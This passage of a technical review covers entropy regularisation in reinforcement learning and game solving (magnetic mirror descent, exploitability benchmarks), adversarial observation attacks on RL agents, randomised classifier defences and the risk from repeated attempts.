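Regularised Nash dynamics changes the reward, while magnetic mirror descent puts the penalty in the policy update. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call the reference policy $\rho$ a magnet, because it attracts the learner. Each update solves

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\;\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_t(a)] - \sigma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\rho) - \frac1\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_t)\Big].$$

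The first term seeks reward, the second keeps the policy near the magnet, and the third limits the size of the step. The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\sigma\eta}\,e^{\eta Q_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\sigma\eta)}.$$

In each update, a player estimates the value of each action against the opponent's current policy, multiplies the old probabilities by $e^{\eta Q_t}$, mixes in the magnet, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The opponent does the same with its own payoffs. With a uniform magnet, this is the entropy-regularised update from the rock-paper-scissors example.

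For a game with a single move, Sokota and colleagues prove that the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\sigma$ per update if $\eta$ is at most $\sigma/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff in absolute value. A smaller $\sigma$ therefore weakens the pull of the magnet and requires smaller steps. They extend the result to sequential games in which the players represent their policies as probabilities of whole sequences of moves. The version most like ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates each decision separately, converged in their experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

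According to *NashDreamer* (2026), training with a fixed uniform magnet and a positive $\sigma$ generally leaves some exploitability, however long it runs. Lowering $\sigma$ or moving the magnet may remove it, but the paper notes that there is no known proof that magnetic mirror descent converges with either change.

Sokota and colleagues tested both remedies in four small games, including simplified forms of poker, and compared them with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard way of solving games with hidden information. CFR adds up how much better each alternative would have done at every decision and shifts probability towards the alternatives with the highest totals. Both versions of magnetic mirror descent did about as well as CFR or better, although CFR+, an improved version of CFR, did best. In Leduc poker, a two-player game with a very small deck, magnetic mirror descent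 reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, whereas an earlier regularised method had needed 200,000.

They then trained neural networks on two larger games, each played on nine cells with the opponent's moves hidden. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players try to get three in a row. In abrupt dark hex, they try to connect opposite sides of the board, and a player who chooses an occupied cell loses the turn. Sokota and colleagues trained a challenger for 10 million steps to approximate a best response. Magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of 0.15 in tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in hex. It did substantially better than a neural version of fictitious play and PPO, whose exploitability did not reliably fall during training.

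### Exact measurements in larger games

PPO may have done poorly because of its settings. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, noticed that magnetic mirror descent uses more entropy regularisation than PPO usually does, and suspected that earlier comparisons had tuned PPO badly. To test this, they wrote software that computes exact best responses in five games with millions of distinct decision points. The games were a form of liar's dice and two versions each of phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex.

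They compared three policy-gradient methods (PPO, the related PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with four algorithms built specifically for games: regularised Nash dynamics and three neural methods, based on fictitious play, CFR, and best responses to a growing population of policies. For each game and algorithm, they tried 50 random settings three times each, then ran the five best settings ten more times each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps.

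The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal. Regularised Nash dynamics and neural fictitious play sometimes matched them but usually did worse. The other two methods were mostly uncompetitive. The table gives some of the exploitability figures. A value of 1 means a best-responding opponent wins every game, and 0 means it can only break even on average over both seats.

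| Method | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt dark hex |
|---|---|---|
| Population of policies, median setting | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Population of policies, best tenth of settings | 0.79 or lower | 0.75 or lower |
| Magnetic mirror descent, neural network (approximate) | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Discounted CFR, exact tables | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

The figures of 0.14 and 0.20 come from Rudolph and colleagues' check that their version of magnetic mirror descent reproduced the earlier results. They are far better than the population method's, but a perfect opponent would still win noticeably more than it lost. The table-based solver does much better because it works through the whole game, which is impossible in a game as large as Stratego.

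One of the five games shows that hidden information does not always require randomness. In the ordinary version of dark hex on this board, a player who chooses an occupied cell may try another. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic strategy with zero entropy that always wins for the first player, so no opponent can exploit it.

### How much of the effect is due to the entropy coefficient

Rudolph and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of entropy on exploitability. They drew the entropy coefficient independently of the other settings, so differences in those settings should roughly average out. Exploitability changed drastically with the coefficient and was lowest on average when the coefficient was between 0.05 and 0.2. The default coefficients for PPO in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. The library that Sokota and colleagues used for PPO has a default of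 zero, which could explain why PPO did so badly in their tests.

The experiment is limited evidence for the effect of randomness, for three reasons. The coefficients ranged from about 0.006 to 0.4, so there were no runs without an entropy bonus. PPO rescales its estimates of how good each action is, so a coefficient of 0.05 does not correspond directly to $\sigma = 0.05$ in the hiding game. The bonus was also present throughout training, so much of the gain could have come from stopping the cycles during learning rather than from randomness in the finished policy.

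*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained PPO agents on a four-player card game with different entropy coefficients. Without an entropy bonus, the policy became steadily less random during training. Agents performed best with a coefficient of 0.05 and worse with larger ones. The study did not measure how much an opponent dedicated to exploiting the agents could gain.

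| Study | What varied | Included no bonus | Measured exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokota and colleagues, small games | σ, with the step size set to a tenth of it | No | Yes |
| Rudolph and colleagues | Entropy coefficient, with other settings drawn at random | No | Yes |
| Big 2 | Entropy coefficient | Yes | No |
| DeepNash | No comparison of coefficients in its game results | No | No |

A more decisive test would be to train agents with and without the bonus, freeze them, and compute exact best responses to both their stochastic policies and deterministic versions of those policies. Rudolph and colleagues' software makes this practical for their five games.

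### Shared interests and more than two players

The convergence argument depends on the payoff terms cancelling, which happens because one player's gain is the other's loss. Sokota and colleagues note that the equilibrium conditions for other games can take the same mathematical form, but that monotonicity, the property that makes them efficient to solve, holds in zero-sum games and not in general.

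A game of shared interests can have more than one regularised equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose A or B and both earn 1 if they match. At $\sigma = 0.25$ there are three regularised equilibria, in which both players choose A with probability 0.979, 0.5 or 0.021. Two players trained together to favour A will match 96% of the time. If the players come from separate training runs, one that settled on A and one that settled on B, they will match only 4% of the time. At $\sigma = 0.5$ or above, only the even mixture remains, and the players match half the time.

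Part of the bound on exploitability holds in any game. A player at a regularised equilibrium can gain at most $\sigma\ln n$ by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In a two-player zero-sum game, this also limits how much an opponent can hurt the agent, because the opponent can gain only by hurting the agent. In other games, an opponent may be able to do great harm while losing little itself, and the bound does not limit that harm.

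With three or more players, opponents can also work together, even in a zero-sum game. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one player differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them, and otherwise nobody pays. Tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium for all three, with or without an entropy bonus, and each earns 0 on average. But if two of them secretly agree to always make the same choice, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per round. The third player's policy already has the highest possible entropy, and if the other two base their choice on a shared secret coin toss, no other policy would do better.

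## Attacks on observations and repeated attempts

Players in a game gain by anticipating each other's moves, but two other kinds of adversary can harm an agent without anticipating anything. One alters the agent's observations so that the agent picks a bad action, and the other repeats the same attempt until the agent happens to pick one.

### How a soft policy responds to shifted values

An agent often computes its action values from an observation, such as a camera image. An adversary who alters the image changes these values without changing the true state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for soft policies on the grounds that deterministic ones can become brittle when the agent's estimate of the state is noisy. It doesn't test this claim, but Mai and Jaillet's bound on how far wrong values can change a soft policy applies here too. A slightly sharper bound follows from the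 Boltzmann formula.

Suppose an attack shifts every action value by at most $\delta$. Each term $\exp(Q(a)/\sigma)$ then changes by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\sigma}$, and so does their sum. Each action's probability is the ratio of the two, so

$$e^{-2\delta/\sigma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_{\text{attacked}}(a)}{\pi(a)} \;\le\; e^{2\delta/\sigma}.$$

A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value, has no such bound. If two actions are worth 1 and 0.99, an attack that lowers the first value by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01 reverses their order, and the agent always takes the worse action. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the same attack lowers the Boltzmann probability of the better action only from 0.505 to 0.495.

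However, an agent loses little value by switching between nearly tied actions. An attack of size $\delta$ can only make a greedy agent choose an action whose true value is within $2\delta$ of the best. The table shows the expected loss in a single decision between two actions, with $\delta = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Gap between the actions | Greedy, attacked | Boltzmann, not attacked | Boltzmann, attacked |
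|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

When the gap is below 0.5, the Boltzmann policy does better under attack because the attack makes the greedy agent choose wrongly every time. At larger gaps, the greedy agent loses nothing, while the Boltzmann policy loses some reward to its randomness even without an attack, and the attack increases that loss.

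The bound also weakens quickly as $\delta$ grows. At $\delta = \sigma$ it allows an action's probability to rise about sevenfold, and at $\delta = 5\sigma$ about 22,000-fold. Softness does not limit $\delta$, which depends on how strongly the agent's neural network reacts to a change in its input. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked a deep Q-network (DQN) that played the video game Pong perfectly, scoring 21. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range reduced the score to −21, the lowest possible.

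### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang and colleagues describe such attacks with a state-adversarial MDP. For each true state $s$, a set $B(s)$ lists the observations that the adversary may show the agent. The agent draws its action from its policy for the false observation $\hat s$, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state. The worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies

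$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\tilde V(s')\Big].$$

Like any opponent of a fixed policy, the adversary has a deterministic best response, which specifies one observation to show in each state. It doesn't need to know which action the agent will draw.

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any stochastic one. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can fail under observation attacks, using an example with three states in a circle. The agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's list of transitions contains misprints, but this version matches its results.) The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$.

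Without an attack, the best policy earns 1 at every step and has a value of 100. The next table gives each policy's value under the worst attack. The values for the deterministic and uniform policies come from the paper, and the rest follow from the same rules.

| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
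| Boltzmann, σ = 1 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| Boltzmann, σ = 4 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Uniform | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.9, whatever the observation | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

No deterministic policy matches the uniform one from all three starting states, which is the theorem's claim. But an agent that starts in state 2 or 3 does better by always staying. If all three starting states are equally likely, always staying is worth 66.7 on average, compared with 50 for the uniform policy.

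The uniform policy and the policy in the last row are immune to the attack because each ignores its observations. The last-row policy beats the uniform policy from every starting state, although its entropy is only 0.325 nats per step compared with 0.693. The soft-optimal policies become more robust as $\sigma$ rises, but in this example they never guarantee more than 50.

A second theorem is that sometimes no memoryless policy is best from every starting state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) extends this to agents that remember earlier observations. It also shows that once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed, the policies with the best guarantee are the agent's equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game. As in the hiding game, the right amount of randomness then depends on the payoffs and what the adversary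 can do.

Kaplowitz and colleagues computed approximate equilibria for small problems, including 12 decisions of the video game Freeway. The agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary. With an adversary, it was 0.817 when both players had memory and 0.759 when neither did. Memory helped the agent detect false observations. In a smaller example, memory helped the adversary more and lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0. With Freeway's default settings, false observations didn't matter because the agent could follow an optimal deterministic plan without using the screen, so the researchers had to make the starting position uncertain.

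### Consistency across observations

Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss for any policy. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, an attack on the observations can lower the policy's value by at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\;\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

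This gives softness some formal support. For a Boltzmann policy, an attack that shifts the action values by at most $\delta$ changes the odds of any set of actions by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta/\sigma}$, so $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is at most $\delta/(2\sigma)$. But the guarantee is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound multiplies the distance by about 19,800, while no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when $\delta$ is below about 1% of $\sigma$.

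It is more practical to directly reduce how much altered observations can change the agent's behaviour. During training, Zhang and colleagues search for the permitted change to the observation that most affects the agent's behaviour, and penalise that effect. The method also works for deterministic agents. For DQN, the penalty encourages the network to rank the same action first after any permitted change. The resulting Pong agent still scored 21 under attack. In Freeway, the attack reduced an ordinary agent's score from 34 to 0, and that of the agent trained with the penalty from 33.9 to 23.7.

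Two of their robot tasks allow a rough comparison of PPO, which trains a stochastic policy, and DDPG, which trains a deterministic one. Both faced the same kinds of attack with the same limits. The table gives the average reward with and without the strongest attack.

| Task and algorithm | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
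| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 3,302 | 606 | 3,128 | 1,202 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 | 914 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Walker2d, DDPG | 1,870 | 790 | 4,540 | 1,986 |

With the penalty, the two kinds of policy scored almost the same under attack. Without it, PPO lost a slightly smaller share of its reward on Hopper and a larger share on Walker2d. The algorithms differ in much more than randomness, so this is weak evidence either way, but the stochastic policies showed no sign of a large advantage.

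Later work has mostly continued in this direction. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) proves bounds that help explain why penalising the KL divergence between the normal policy and the policy under attack improves robustness. Its method adjusts the weight of the penalty automatically during training, much as soft actor-critic can adjust $\sigma$. An entropy bonus in effect compares the policy with a uniform policy, but this penalty compares it with itself under a different observation, so a completely predictable agent can keep this penalty low.

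*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that some methods using such penalties were not robust enough against stronger attacks. One response, used in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), is to alternate between training the agent and training an adversary to attack it.

### Experiments that vary the entropy

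*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) is the most direct test of whether an entropy bonus helps against these attacks. It trained soft actor-critic agents with safety limits, using several entropy coefficients, and subjected them to the same two attacks. The agents almost never broke the limits when they were not attacked, but they were vulnerable to both attacks, and raising the entropy did not make them more robust.

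In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) found more encouraging results using random noise instead of an adversary. They trained ten PPO agents at each of five entropy coefficients, including zero, to control two chaotic systems. After training without noise, they added Gaussian noise to the observations and measured how much performance fell. Agents trained with an entropy bonus lost less performance, up to an intermediate coefficient. Above that coefficient, robustness kept improving for one system but worsened for the other.

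The entropy coefficient in this study fell to zero a quarter of the way through training, so the benefit probably didn't come from a bonus that kept the finished policies random. The researchers suggest that it came from smoother networks. Measures of the size of the network's weights, which limit how sharply its output can react to its input, followed roughly the same pattern as robustness. Training with entropy may therefore have reduced $\delta$ in the earlier bound, which would also help against an adversary, but average noise is a much easier test than the worst permitted change.

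*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* reports mixed results for variants of soft actor-critic under adversarial attacks. The variants with more entropy made smaller, more cautious movements, and according to the paper, such agents should recover better from disturbances. But a variant with less entropy had higher median scores on two of the tasks.

Attacks can also carry over from deterministic agents to stochastic ones. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that attacks designed for DQN remained effective in strategy games against agents trained with PPO and A2C, which both learn stochastic policies.

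*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, includes an attack that alters the agent's observations to make its policy more random. In robot control, small increases in randomness can add up to unstable movements or missed contacts. The attacked agent therefore performs worse even though it is harder to predict.

Controlled comparisons are scarce, especially recent ones with a real adversary. It would help to compare a trained soft-Q agent with its deterministic version, which Eysenbach and Levine's peg test did not do, by searching separately for the worst observations against each.

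### Averaging over the randomness

Researchers have also tried randomness as a defence for image classifiers. To make a classifier mislabel an image, an attacker usually follows the gradient, which measures how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. If the classifier adds random noise to the image or to its own calculations, the attacker gets a different gradient every time and may fail to make progress.

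*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists randomness as one of three ways a defence can hide its gradient without removing the weakness. It found that seven defences presented at one machine-learning conference relied on hidden gradients. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) explains that attackers counter randomness by computing the gradient many times and taking the mean, a method called expectation over transformation. The mean approaches the gradient of the classifier's average error. If the noise in one gradient is ten times as large as the true gradient, averaging 10,000 gradients reduces the noise to about a tenth of the true gradient.

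A soft-Q agent's randomness protects it even less against an attacker who has a copy of its network. The network gives the probability of every action, so the attacker can calculate the average effect of a false observation without sampling any actions. The equation for the state-adversarial MDP contains the same average.

This advantage requires knowledge of the agent. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found that randomness helped against attackers with little or partial knowledge of the system, but could not stop one who knew all of it. Random defences are also easy to overestimate. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that a defence can pass the usual five checks for hidden gradients even when it appears strong only because its gradients are hidden.

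Defenders of randomisation reply that averaging does not remove all of its benefit. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat the problem as a zero-sum game and prove that, in their setting, for any deterministic classifier there is a randomised one that performs better. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two classifiers, but no single change to the image fools both. Either classifier alone would fail every time. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, any single change succeeds at most half the time, even if the attacker uses averaging to find the best one.

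Pinot and colleagues' randomised classifier classified 55% of small photographs correctly under an attack adapted to it. A standard defence, which trains the classifier on attacked images, scored 42%. The two defences are built differently, so randomness may not explain the whole gap. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) extends the theory with guarantees for a broad class of randomised classifiers. The paper also notes that most defences of all kinds had offered only limited protection against more sophisticated attacks.

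*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of a defence's strength comes from its randomness. The paper fixed the random seed in three randomised defences, so that each always treated the same image the same way. Two of them became no weaker in practice. The third defence adds noise to an image and then removes it with a separate model. The defence's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but alternating between three patterns restored it completely. Most of the protection therefore came from cleaning the image or combining several predictions.

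### Trying again until a rare action occurs

Even when randomness helps, the benefit may last for only one attempt. In the example with two classifiers, an attacker who can submit the same image seven times has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once.

In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

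$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On any given input, a deterministic policy either always fails or never fails. Suppose a random agent has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any of 1,000 inputs, and a deterministic agent samples from the same policy once for each input and then repeats that choice. On the first attempt, each agent fails on about 10 inputs. After 100 attempts at every input, the random agent has failed at least once on about 634, while the deterministic agent has still failed on about 10.

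Lucas and colleagues make this comparison for classifiers. Their attacker resubmits the same image and doesn't need to know how the classifier works. A defence that votes over many noisy copies of the image became less accurate with each attempt, while the accuracy of the fixed-seed version stayed the same. Voting over 100 copies made the random version more consistent, but its accuracy still fell below that of the fixed-seed version.

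If the agent's choice is fixed, an attacker who finds one of the 10 bad inputs can exploit it every time. Determinism protects only against repeated attempts with exactly the same input, so an attacker can also change the input slightly to give the agent new chances to fail.

For a soft-Q agent, the problem follows from the Boltzmann formula, which gives every action a positive probability. With one good action and one disastrous action whose value is lower by $\Delta$, the chance of disaster is about $e^{-\Delta/\sigma}$ per attempt. Keeping the total risk over $N$ attempts below $\varepsilon$ requires roughly

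$$\Delta \;\ge\; \sigma\ln(N/\varepsilon).$$

For a total risk of 1%, the gap must be about $9.2\sigma$ for 100 attempts and $18.4\sigma$ for a million. Every tenfold increase in attempts adds $2.3\sigma$. A designer can reduce the risk by lowering $\sigma$ or by removing very unlikely actions, as DeepNash does in Stratego, but either change makes the agent less random.

An attacker can also combine false observations with repetition. Suppose the policy normally takes the disastrous action with a probability of 0.01%, so that 1,000 attempts have a 9.5% chance of causing it at least once. An attack with $\delta = \sigma$ could raise the probability per attempt to as much as 0.074%, and the chance over 1,000 attempts to as much as 52%.

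Rare failures are hard to find in advance. If a failure occurs in 0.01% of attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts would miss it about nine times out of ten, but a million uses would produce about 100 such failures. Language models have the same problem under repeated sampling because they can answer the same request differently each time.

How much repeated attempts help an attacker depends on the consequences of failure. Lucas and colleagues consider a system that is cheap and safe to query. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1% and each failure leads to capture with probability 10%, an attacker who keeps trying until success or capture has only a 9.2% chance of succeeding. If every failure leads to capture, the chance is 1%. A robber who meets the guards at a bridge seldom gets a second try, so random patrols are much less vulnerable to repeated attempts than software that anyone can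 query thousands of times.
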